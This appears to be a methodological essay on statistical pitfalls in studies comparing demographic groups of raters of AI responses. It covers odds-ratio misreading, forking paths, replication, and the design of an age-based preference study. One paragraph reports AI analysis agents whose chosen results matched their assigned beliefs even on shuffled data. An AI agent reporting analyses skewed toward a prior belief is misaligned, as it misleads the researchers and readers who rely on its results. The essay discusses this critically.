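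The statistical model also has a random term for "context", which could mean the individual response or the type of instruction behind it. It most likely covers only the instructions, because the appendix uses "context" for five instructions given to the AI model before the prompt. Leaving out a term for each response shouldn't bias the group gaps, because the responses were drawn at random. But the statistical model can't show whether groups disagree about particular kinds of response. One of the five instructions told the AI model to answer as a Republican voter, and another told it to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Conservatives may have found those answers more sensitive than liberals did but agreed with liberals about the rest. The average gap would then depend on how many responses came from each instruction.

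### Older raters, or only those in their fifties?

Raters aged 51–60 gave lower helpfulness ratings than those aged 18–30 (odds ratio 0.59), but the odds ratios were closer to 1 for raters in their forties (0.94) and those over 60 (0.91, p = 0.61). So the results don't show that people find AI responses less helpful as they get older.

The results don't show that the effect disappears at 60 either. Only 46 raters were over 60, and the published estimate and p-value imply an interval for their odds ratio of about 0.63 to 1.31, which includes both a substantial fall and a modest rise. We estimate that the difference between the two older groups has a p-value of about 0.05, before any correction for testing the pattern only after we noticed it. People in their fifties might really differ from both older and younger raters, but it is also possible that everyone over 50 is moderately less satisfied,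 or that these 94 people were unusually hard to please.

The choice of age groups affects the strength of the evidence. Using the published estimates and group sizes, we can roughly calculate what other reasonable groupings would have given:

| How the analyst treats age | Approximate p-value for helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Compare ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 0.0001 |
| Compare everyone over 50 with 18–30 | 0.0009 |
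| Test for a steady trend across the five age bands | 0.008 |

The first would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 70 tests, the second would narrowly miss it, and the trend would fail both corrections. Ten-year bands are an ordinary choice, and nothing suggests that Ali and colleagues picked them to get this result. Still, a reader who sees only one version of the analysis can't tell how much the result depends on that choice.

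### Choices that depend on the data

A correction for 70 tests covers only the tests that appear in the table. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher can have a multiple comparisons problem after running a single test. The p-value is valid only if the researcher would have run the same test on any data. If different data would have led to a different but equally reasonable test, the actual false positive rate is higher than 5%.

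They imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on maths problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. The pattern might appear only among men, which would fit the theory that men are more ideological, or only among women, which would fit the theory that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification into Democrats and Republicans, and what to do with independents. A researcher who makes sensible choices after looking at the data can reach a significant result without trying a second test or intending to mislead.

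Studies of raters involve many such choices. Ali and colleagues merged "conservative" with "rather conservative" to get larger groups, and reduced the five-point scale to agree, neutral and disagree to make the model more stable. They also removed about 25% of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving uniform answers. Each decision is defensible. But another team that considered three ways to group political views, three versions of the rating scale and two filters would have 18 versions of every political comparison, and its results table might show only one. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60%. Because the results would be highly correlated, the chance would be well below that, but still above 5%.

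Ali and colleagues also used the significant results to decide what to study next. They trained seven language models on ratings from different groups, using toxicity to compare men and women and emotional awareness to compare political and ethnic groups. For example, models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on Black raters' feedback. The effects were consistent across the seven models, which shows that the two sets of ratings affect training differently. But all seven models learned from the same raters, so the consistency doesn't show that Black and White people in general would produce the same difference. Training models on ratings from randomly divided groups would show how large a difference chance can produce.

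Experiments with many analysts show how much these choices can matter. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites another study, in which 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

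AI agents make it cheap to explore many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data but opposite beliefs, for example, that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report, and each analysis cost about $1.68. Nobody told the agents to reach a particular conclusion, but their results tended to match their assigned beliefs, even when the immigration data had been shuffled to remove any real link. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports on the original data.

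None of these experiments used ratings of AI responses. But anyone can download several of the main rater datasets, and an agent could try hundreds of combinations of traits, filters and outcomes in an afternoon. Miao and colleagues suggest reporting an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. A low m-value would mean that most plausible analyses give a less extreme result than the one reported.

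### What does "18% less toxic" mean?

Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. This sounds like an 18% lower toxicity score, or 18% fewer men calling a response toxic, but it is an odds ratio of 0.82. A man's odds of agreeing that a response is toxic are 0.82 times those of a woman with otherwise similar characteristics. To turn an odds ratio into a percentage, we need to know the reference group's probability $p$:

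$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{OR \times p}{1 - p + OR \times p}$$

If 50% of women agree that a response is toxic, about 45% of men will. The reported 44% increase in Black raters' scores for emotional awareness is an odds ratio of 1.44, which would raise agreement from 50% to 59%. The table converts these and other headline figures into agreement rates, using three starting rates.

| Reported effect | Odds ratio | If 20% of the reference group agree | If 50% agree | If 80% agree |
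|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men: 18% less toxic | 0.82 | 17% | 45% | 77% |
| Conservatives: 27.9% more sensitive | 1.28 | 24% | 56% | 84% |
| Black raters: 44% more emotionally aware | 1.44 | 26% | 59% | 85% |
| Black raters: 58% more sensitive | 1.58 | 28% | 61% | 86% |
| Ages 51–60: 40.6% less helpful | 0.59 | 13% | 37% | 70% |

These conversions apply to raters of typical strictness. Averaged over everyone in a group, the differences would be slightly smaller. (The abstract of Ali and colleagues gives the 27.9% figure for emotional awareness, but in the results it belongs to sensitivity.)

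The estimates are also uncertain. From a 50% baseline, the 95% interval for the gender gap in toxicity ratings is about 2 to 8 points, and the interval for Black raters' emotional awareness ratings is about 4 to 14 points. A 5-point gap can still matter near a safety threshold, but it is much smaller than "18% less toxic" suggests.

Medical researchers have struggled with the same confusion for decades. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a subsidy for malaria tests. People who received it were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, but the odds ratio was 2.7. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. If 5% of women called a response toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 would mean that about 4.1% of men did, which is about 18% fewer.

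In 1999, a study of how doctors treat chest pain led to national headlines about race and sex bias. According to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, critics pointed out that doctors had recommended a heart test for about nine in ten White men, Black men and White women, and for eight in ten Black women. These rates correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, which give an odds ratio of 0.44, although the rates differ by only 10 percentage points. The researchers conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The gap was still worth investigating, but it was much smaller than the 40% difference that people had taken from the study.

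### One conversation out of hundreds

The gap is much larger for the conversation about "the lynching tree" that opens Homan and colleagues' paper, where 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters considered the chatbot's reply unsafe. The difference is 34 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 60, p-value about 0.02).

That would be reasonable evidence if the study had included only this conversation, but Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration from a dataset of 1,340, and the same 104 raters judged 350 of those. Even if Black and White raters did not differ on any of the 350, we would expect about 17 significant gaps at the 5% level. With groups of this size, a gap would have to reach about 55 points to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 350 tests. Choosing a striking example also tends to exaggerate the gap, because conversations where chance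 widened the difference are more likely to stand out.

Given the content of the conversation, a real gap is more plausible than it would seem from these numbers alone. Lynching was a form of racial terror aimed mainly at Black Americans, and Homan and colleagues suggest that this history makes Black raters more sensitive to the phrase. We might have predicted the direction of the gap without seeing any ratings. The direction also fits Sachdeva and colleagues' finding that Black raters responded more strongly to hateful comments about Black people, by about 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

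Partial pooling can combine this background knowledge with the 48 ratings. Suppose that true gaps between Black and White raters have a standard deviation of 10 points across conversations. For an arbitrary conversation, where we expect no gap on average, an observed gap of 34 points would shrink to about 12, with an interval from −4 to 28. If we expect an average gap of 10 points for conversations about racial violence, the estimate is about 18 points, with an interval from 2 to 34. The standard deviation is a guess, and neither calculation fully accounts for how the example was selected. But the same ratings are more convincing when there was already good reason to expect a gap.

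However, such a reason is easy to find after seeing the result. If more White raters had objected, someone might have suggested they were anxious about appearing racist. A better test would be to identify every conversation that mentions racial violence before looking at the ratings, then compare the average gap on those conversations with the average gap on the rest. This would cancel out any difference in how strict the groups are in general.

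## Do findings repeat across datasets, and why are so many designs weak?

One way to check a difference between demographic groups is to look for it again with other raters and other items. Correcting for multiple tests does not replace this check, because every test in a study may depend on the same few people.

Three early studies of online comments are often cited as evidence that a rater's group matters. *Annotators with Attitudes* linked toxicity ratings to raters' identities and attitudes. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues had about 17,000 people rate 20 comments each and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues gave the same comments to three pools of US raters, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. The pools' ratings differed significantly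 on comments about those identities. The three studies mostly examined different traits, so they provide little evidence on whether any one result repeats.

### Which gaps repeat?

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared the same rater traits in three datasets of Wikipedia comments. About ten people judged each comment, looking for personal attacks in one dataset, aggression in another and toxicity in the third. In all three, women flagged 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more comments than men, raters over 30 flagged 2.6 to 3.1 points more than younger raters, and native English speakers flagged 5.1 to 7.1 points more than other raters. This is weaker evidence of replication than three independent datasets would provide, because two of the datasets contain the same comments and all three come from one project on one crowd platform.

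Raters without a bachelor's degree also flagged 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points more comments than graduates. But when the researchers analyzed raters instead of individual labels, scoring each rater on how often they agreed with the majority about flagged comments and about unflagged ones, education made no significant difference to either score in any dataset. That analysis also controlled for age, gender and language, which may explain part of the education gap.

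Biester, Sharma and colleagues looked for gender differences in four standard language datasets and mostly found no significant ones (*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*). Their tasks included judging the emotion in a text, so the result doesn't contradict a gender gap in ratings of harm.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, used choices instead of ratings. Its 550 participants read short dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit their fear to their team. Ten people chose the better course of action in each of 2,262 dilemmas. One option always expressed a trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and the other expressed its opposite. Women chose the empathetic option 41% of the time and men 43%, and both chose the assertive option 49% of the time. The largest difference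 between sizeable groups was by age. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups.

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe these rates as consistent across groups but report no confidence intervals or significance tests. If all raters did a similar amount of work, about 85 of them were under 35. If differences between raters account for 10% of the variance, the age difference is slightly more than two standard errors, which would not be surprising by chance for the largest of many comparisons. The averages could also hide disagreements about particular dilemmas, and most of the raters were from the US or the UK.

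The table compares the direction of three gaps across the studies so far.

| Possible pattern | Results that fit | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Women rate content as more harmful than men do | DIVE, PluriHarms, the toxicity ratings of Ali and colleagues, and the three Wikipedia datasets | D3, where the overall gap was only 0.03 points and reversed in some regions |
| Black raters rate content as more harmful than White raters do | POPQUORN, and Sachdeva and colleagues' comments about Black people | Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, which were almost identical, and PluriHarms, with no significant overall gap by ethnicity |
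| Older raters flag more than younger ones | The three Wikipedia datasets | Kumar and colleagues, who found that young adults flagged more |

The gender pattern repeats most often, though the gaps are small. The evidence on age is inconsistent, and the evidence on race seems to depend on the content being rated.

### Do groups differ mainly over content about themselves?

If groups differ mainly over content about their own members, a dataset with little such content could show no overall gap. In Homan and colleagues' hand-picked conversation about "the lynching tree", Black and White raters differed by 34 points, but women and men differed by only 6 (61% against 55%). Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black raters responded more strongly to hateful comments about Black people, which is better evidence because it doesn't rest on a single conversation.

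But differences over content about raters' own groups can't easily explain every gap. If 5% of the Wikipedia comments were about women, and women and men judged all the others identically, women would have to flag the comments about women 54 percentage points more often than men to produce an overall gap of 2.7 points. More likely, women were slightly stricter about many kinds of comment. Groups may still differ more over content about themselves than over other content, but testing this means comparing two gaps, which takes far more raters than detecting one.

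A gap can also change because researchers ask a different question. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) asked people from different demographic groups to find arguments in the same documents under several sets of guidelines. The differences between groups varied widely with the guidelines, and the researchers rule out task complexity as the explanation. So two studies with similar raters may find different gaps if one asks whether a comment is toxic and the other asks whether it is hateful.

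### Do language models agree more with some groups?

Other researchers compare groups indirectly, by testing whether a language model's labels match one group's labels better than another's. The results are hard to interpret, because a model will match a group less well if its members label carelessly, even if they hold the same views as everyone else. Two groups can also match the model equally well and still disagree with each other.

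*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) lists several contradictory results. Sun and colleagues found that models agreed best with White raters and women in POPQUORN. Schäfer and colleagues used the same dataset and confirmed the result for White raters, but not for women. In a different dataset, Santy and colleagues found that models agreed best with Asian Americans. Movva, Koh and Pierson found no clear pattern for GPT-4 in DICES, and concluded that they would need more data to settle the question.

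Alipour and colleagues then tested two models on 219,359 ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. They averaged each group's ratings of a text and correlated these averages with the model's labels. Both models matched women better than men in four datasets and men better than women in the fifth, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). The interval for the difference included zero in three of those four datasets but excluded it in SBIC. However, SBIC's 109,349 labels came from only 280 people, and the researchers resampled labels instead of people, so the reversal may be as unreliable as the original pattern.

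The models' labels correlated less with Black raters' averages than with White raters' in all five datasets, and no other difference appeared in all five. The table shows the correlations for one model, GPT-4o mini, and our rough estimates of how many raters each average includes.

| Dataset | White raters per text | Black raters per text, where there were any | Correlation with White average | Correlation with Black average |
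|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annotators with Attitudes* | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| NLPositionality | 9.2 | 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| POPQUORN | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| SBIC | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The number of raters matters because an average of six people's ratings contains less noise than one person's, so it correlates better with almost anything related to the text. If a single rater's scores have a correlation of $r_1$ with the model's and $\rho$ with another rater's, the average of $k$ raters has a correlation with the model of

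$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Suppose that $r_1$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is 0.25 for all raters, Black or White. With the numbers of raters in POPQUORN, the model would have a correlation of 0.66 with the White average and 0.47 with the Black average. This gap of 0.19 would appear without any difference between the groups, and the observed gap was 0.25. The observed gaps are also widest in POPQUORN and NLPositionality, where White raters most outnumber Black raters on each text. The gap is only 0.08 in *Annotators with Attitudes*, where we might expect the most disagreement because the posts were potentially offensive to Black people.

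Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on individual labels, which avoids this problem. If a model matched 60% of White raters' labels, the estimates imply that it would match about 58% of Black raters' and 56% of Asian raters'. These differences were highly significant, but the regression has no term for the rater, and half of its labels come from the 280 people in SBIC. Demographics and the choice of dataset together explained very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015). Adding the label itself and measures such as the difficulty of the text and the strictness of the rater raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213.

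In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared individual raters' labels from four tasks with labels from three models. Within a dataset, the models tended to agree more with the same groups, but those groups differed across datasets. The models agreed more with White raters on the offensiveness and politeness of POPQUORN texts, and more with non-White raters on the toxicity of NLPositionality posts. They mostly agreed less with men, except on Wikipedia comments. The estimated probabilities of agreement ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55. Disagreement among human raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with individual raters far better than any demographic trait did.

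The two studies seem to contradict each other on NLPositionality. Alipour and colleagues found a much better match with White raters than with Black raters, while Brown and colleagues found less agreement with White raters than with everyone else. Brown and colleagues put all non-White raters in one group, and Asian raters were probably the largest part of it. They also asked the models about toxicity, although the human raters had judged hate speech. Alipour and colleagues count 412 raters, Brown and colleagues count 1,082, and Saakyan and colleagues count 505. Saakyan and colleagues also warn that the dataset identifies sessions, so one person may appear as several raters.

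*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's error rate depended on the rater's group. None of the 21 tests was significant after a Bonferroni correction. But the analysis used only 1,000 ratings per dataset, and some groups had as few as 30. If a model disagrees with 25% of a group's labels, the standard error of that rate with 30 independent labels is about 8 percentage points, so the tests could have detected only very large differences for the smallest groups.

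### Why did three AI judges fail among Latinx raters?

Three AI judges failed *AltRA-Test* among the 22 Latinx raters in DICES-350. Two of them failed only in that group, and the other also failed in two other groups. The judges may have failed among Latinx raters because the group was too small.

The test draws three human ratings of a conversation, replaces one with the AI judge's rating, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Each panel has three ratings whatever the size of the group, and the two judges that failed only among Latinx raters passed in groups of 16 and 7 people. Small size alone therefore doesn't cause a failure, but it does make the result uncertain. The test resamples conversations, not people, so it doesn't account for chance in which 22 people took part. The failures were also narrow, and the four judges that had passed with all raters pooled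 went through 52 group tests in total.

Another explanation is that the test was hardest to pass in the Latinx group. Let $R$ be the agreement among human raters and $A$ the agreement between the AI judge and those raters, both corrected for chance. If the judge uses each label as often as the raters do, the formulas in *AltRA-Test* imply that, apart from sampling error, it passes when

$$A > R - 0.15\,(1-R)$$

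Of the 13 groups, Latinx raters agreed with each other the most, at 0.25, and White raters the least, at 0.14. A judge therefore needs an agreement of about 0.14 with Latinx raters to pass, but only about 0.01 with White raters. A judge whose agreement with each group was 0.10 would fail among Latinx raters and pass among White raters.

The high agreement among Latinx raters may partly reflect rater quality. *AltRA-Test* used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged as unreliable. None of those 19 was Latinx, so they would tend to lower agreement only in other groups, making the test easier to pass there. Repeating the test on the 104 retained raters would show whether this explains the failures.

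### What eight dataset papers left out

Saakyan and colleagues surveyed how researchers design such studies. They followed citations from prominent safety datasets and searched major conferences for the terms "culture", "dataset" and "safety", finding 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets reported both the demographics and the geographic background of their raters. A keyword search also finds papers that never set out to compare raters, so the low count doesn't mean that the other records were badly designed.

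The eight that qualified still had important gaps:

- Four had crossed designs that balanced each item's raters by country. None balanced its raters by culture, age, gender and ethnicity together.
- Two did not record ethnicity, and only one recorded socio-economic status.
- Most of the original papers analysed either demographics or geography, but not both. The D3 paper considered both, but tested gender, age and socio-economic status one at a time, which can mix up their effects.

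According to Saakyan and colleagues, only one of the original analyses, D3's, used a robust method such as multilevel regression, and none accounted for all the standard demographic traits. The first claim slightly understates the rigor of the PRISM paper, which used clustered standard errors. Three papers relied on measures of agreement within groups, and two on averages or majority votes.

### How a difference in topics becomes a group gap

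Better statistics can't fully correct for a nested design like PRISM's, in which people rated answers to their own questions. Suppose all participants, whatever their age, would give a model the same score on the same question. Suppose also that model M is better at practical questions and model N is better at political ones, and that older participants ask about politics 60% of the time and younger participants 20%.

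| | Score on practical questions | Score on political questions | Average from older participants | Average from younger participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 85 | 45 | 61 | 77 |
| Model N | 75 | 60 | 66 | 72 |

Older participants seem to prefer model N by 5 points, and younger participants seem to prefer model M by 5 points. The two age groups would agree completely if they asked the same questions, so a company would be wrong to conclude from this gap that they want different models. Recruiting more people would only make the estimate of the misleading gap more precise.

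An analyst could compare the groups within each topic, which would remove the gap in this example. With real conversations, that works only if the topics are narrow enough. Within a broad topic like politics, older participants might ask about tax policy and younger ones about student debt. A difference in topics can also hide a real gap. If older participants liked model M's answers more than younger ones did, but also asked harder questions, their average scores for it could be the same.

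### Why weak designs persist

Researchers build most datasets for purposes other than comparing groups of raters. Training a classifier, for example, benefits from many different texts with a few labels each. SBIC suits this purpose, with 44,232 posts and about 2.5 labels per post. To compare groups, it would be better to collect the same 109,349 labels from about 2,200 people labeling 50 posts each, but researchers would have to recruit, screen and instruct almost eight times as many people. Having every rater label every item is also expensive. DICES-350 needed 43,050 overall ratings to cover 350 conversations.

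Many published datasets also omit information that later analysts need. Of the 20 datasets in *AltRA-Test*, seven list the labels for each item but not which rater gave each one. An analyst can't calculate a design effect from such data, or even tell how many people took part. Biester and colleagues call on researchers to record raters' demographics and release individual labels, because most datasets include neither.

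When good data are scarce, researchers reuse data from the same raters. Sun et al., Schäfer et al., Alipour et al. and Brown et al. all reported that models agreed better with White raters in POPQUORN. These aren't independent replications, because all four papers depend on the same Black raters, about 30 people. Their agreement can show that the result doesn't depend on one model or one analysis, but not that it would hold for other raters.

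Results that show no difference also tend to attract less attention. Saakyan and colleagues call it "well established" that perceptions of safety vary with demographics, and cite five studies. They don't mention Biester and colleagues' mostly null results there, which is defensible because Biester and colleagues' tasks were not about safety. But if researchers generally publish and cite positive results more often than null ones, the literature will exaggerate the size and consistency of group gaps. Suppose 100 teams each ran the invented study and the true gap was 2 points. If only the eight or so teams with significant results published, readers would see a gap of about 10 points that nearly always replicated.

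## What study would support a claim about a group?

A study designed around one claim could avoid most of these problems. Age would be a good subject because a large study has already found signs of a difference. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two AI models side by side and pick the better one. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones.

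But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in taste could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, and the analysis has no term for individual raters, some of whom took part more than once. The ranks don't show which features of a response older and younger people weigh differently. The age study below, which is invented, tests whether people aged 55 and over weigh caution against helpfulness differently from people aged 18–34.

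### The claim and the smallest difference that matters

The researchers first need to say which people, questions and outcome their claim covers. Here the people are US adults on one recruitment platform, and the questions are everyday ones about health, money, law and safety at home. The outcome is how often people choose a cautious response over a more helpful one.

Researchers also need to choose the smallest gap that would matter, which depends on how the answer would be used. Suppose a developer would offer older users a more cautious default only if they chose the cautious response at least 5 percentage points more often than younger users. If 50% of younger users and 55% of older users chose it, the odds ratio would be 1.22, a difference of 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The researchers must choose the smallest gap before they see any data, or they could pick one that suits the result.

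### Pairs that differ in the right way

In ordinary conversations, a model rarely has to choose between being cautious and being helpful. When Petrova and colleagues asked raters which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which model was better overall. They recommend using scenarios written to test these qualities.

The age study uses 240 questions on which caution has a price, such as whether it is safe to take a painkiller after a few drinks. Each question has four responses, covering every combination of more or less cautious and more or less helpful. These make three kinds of pair:

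- Trade-off pairs set a cautious, vaguer response against a blunter, more specific one. They provide the main result.
- Caution pairs differ only in caution.
- Helpfulness pairs differ only in helpfulness.

The age groups should differ on the caution pairs if older people care more about caution, and on the helpfulness pairs if older people care less about detail. A group with a larger share of careless raters will show weaker preferences on both kinds of pairs.

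Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an experiment that illustrates why the two features should vary independently. They trained reward models on pairs in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs where the correlation was negative. Models trained on uncorrelated features were 64.5% accurate, compared with 57.8% for models trained with a correlation of 0.9.

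A study needs to take particular care with response length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, and those with more refusal language scored 2.1 points lower. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to scores (0.05 points). These phrases were also barely related to how safe participants thought their chosen response was, so adding "please be careful" to a response may not make it seem more cautious.

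The four responses to a question should therefore have nearly the same number of words, and none should refuse to answer. Before the main study, a separate set of raters should say which response in each pair is more cautious, which is more helpful and whether either contains a mistake. This check needs people from both age groups, because if only younger raters notice that a response is cautious, the main study can't measure how much older raters value its caution.

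### Who judges what

Each rater makes 40 choices: 24 trade-off pairs, four caution pairs, four helpfulness pairs, four repeats and four checks. The pairs rotate so that equal numbers of older and younger people judge each one, and a computer randomizes which response appears on the left.

The repeats come near the end, with the sides swapped, and show whether one age group contradicts itself more often. Such repeats are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research report a person's consistency over time. Researchers also have no agreed rule for how long to wait before asking again, and after 20 minutes some people will still remember their first answer.

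Each of the four checks has one response that plainly answers a different question, so anyone who reads both responses can pass, whatever their values. The researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more checks. This removes 69% of people who answer at random but only about one in 200 careful raters who answer 3% of checks wrong.

A study also needs a rule for handling ties. In Petrova and colleagues' study, the share of ties for overall winner rose from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest, so dropping ties would remove a larger share of older people's answers than younger people's. In the age study, everyone must choose, and can then tick "no real preference".

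### The choice model

Let $\Delta C$ be 1 if the left-hand response is more cautious, −1 if the right-hand one is, and 0 if they are equally cautious. $\Delta H$ does the same for helpfulness, and $\Delta L$ is any remaining difference in length. $G_i$ is ½ for an older rater and −½ for a younger one. For rater $i$ and question $j$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = s_i + (\beta_C + \gamma_C G_i + c_i + v_j + w_j G_i)\,\Delta C + (\beta_H + \gamma_H G_i + h_i)\,\Delta H + \lambda\,\Delta L$$

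| Term | Meaning | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $s_i$ | The rater's habit of choosing the left-hand response | Treating this habit as a taste |
| $\beta_C$, $\beta_H$ | Average weights on caution and helpfulness | Treating a preference everyone shares as an age difference |
| $\gamma_C$, $\gamma_H$ | Age differences in those weights | Confusing a dislike of detail with a liking for caution |
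| $c_i$, $h_i$ | How far this rater's weights differ from the age group's | Counting 24 choices by one person as if 24 people had made them |
| $v_j$ | How strongly this question favours caution | Treating choices about the same question as unrelated |
| $w_j$ | How far the age gap on this question differs from the average gap | Generalising from a few questions that happen to divide the groups |
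| $\lambda$ | Weight on length | Treating a taste for long responses as a taste for help |

In a trade-off pair, the more cautious response is also the less helpful one, so the age gap in log-odds is $\gamma_C - \gamma_H$. The researchers should convert this gap to percentage points for readers.

Other studies of votes between AI responses already use parts of this model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adds differences in length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry model, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) combines differences in length with random terms for groups of questions.

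### How to spend 20,000 judgments

Suppose the researchers can afford 20,000 judgments on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 15 points between raters and 25 points of residual noise. The third column below uses the standard-error formula from the section on sample size. The paid hours assume five minutes of instructions per person and 30 seconds per judgment.

| Raters | Judgments each | Standard error of the age gap | Standard error of one person's average | Paid hours |
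|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 171 |
| 100 | 200 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 175 |
| 400 | 50 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 250 |

Going from 50 raters to 400 cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds and adds only 17% to the paid time. At the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid, total wages rise from about £1,540 to £1,800. Recruitment is harder because the researchers must find, screen and instruct eight times as many people. For a rare group, the platform may not have 200 suitable people.

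The second plan also yields less information about each person, which matters if the researchers want to personalise a model as well as compare groups. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each, and Chen and colleagues found that this was too few to estimate individual tastes well. Personal information improved their predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

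Recent advice on annotation budgets is mostly about how many items to use and how many ratings to collect for each, rather than what a claim about a group requires. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two AI models with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. In every dataset, about 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for the comparison on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that the best split depends on the measure. More items help to match the majority vote, while more ratings per item help to capture the range of opinion.

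Other results point in both directions:

- *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of models more reproducible on a fixed budget.
- *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rankings of systems are more stable with one rating on each of many documents than with two ratings on half as many.
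- *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which is about predicting a panel's labels, finds that spreading labels over more items did better in all 15 budgets it tested, significantly so in 14.

The number of items and the number of ratings per item don't determine how many raters to hire. With 400 items, every item gets 50 ratings whether 50 raters each judge all the items or 400 raters each judge 50 of them. But the standard error is almost three times as large with 50 raters as with 400.

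*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem by tracking who gave each rating. In a dataset of toxic comments, accounting for the fact that the same people rated whole batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare two models on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The paper leaves demographic groups to future work.

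Choices are noisier than ratings. If about half of all choices favour the cautious response and raters' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the residual standard deviation is about 48 points instead of 25. Only 24 of each rater's 40 choices are trade-off pairs, and the age gap will vary between questions, say with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 500 raters making 40 choices each, which is still 20,000 in total, the standard error of the main result is about 1.7 points. That gives 83% power to detect a 5-point gap, compared with about 21% for the plan with 50 raters.

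### Running the study on a computer first

Formulas like these leave out exclusions, uneven groups and careless raters. A simulation can include them all, and it costs almost nothing:

1. Create 250 older and 250 younger raters. Give each a personal leaning towards caution, drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds (about 15 percentage points near 50%).
2. Create 240 questions, each with its own pull towards caution and its own age gap. Let the gaps average 0.2 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.4.
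3. Assign pairs to raters by the planned rotation, calculate the probability of each choice and draw the answers at random.
4. Apply the planned exclusions, fit the planned model and save the estimated gap and its interval.
5. Repeat all of this 1,000 times, then do the same with an average age gap of zero.

The analysis should find a significant gap in about 83% of the first set of runs and about 5% of the second. If the second figure is 12%, the analysis is flawed, and the researchers have learned this before paying anyone.

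Researchers should then check whether the study could find a difference where none exists. Suppose that attentive raters in both age groups choose the cautious response 65% of the time, but 20% of younger raters and 5% of older ones answer at random. Older raters would then seem 2.3 percentage points more cautious. Excluding people who fail two or more attention checks would reduce this false gap to about 0.8 points. Using questions on which attentive raters split evenly would remove it.

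The results depend on the assumed variances. A pilot with 40 people would estimate the standard deviation between raters only to within about 5 points. If the standard deviation were 20 points instead of 15, power would fall from 83% to 67%, so a cautious team would hire more people. Researchers who have a similar dataset can resample its raters and items instead of assuming a particular distribution, as Pandita and colleagues did in their 2026 study.

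### Fixing the plan in advance

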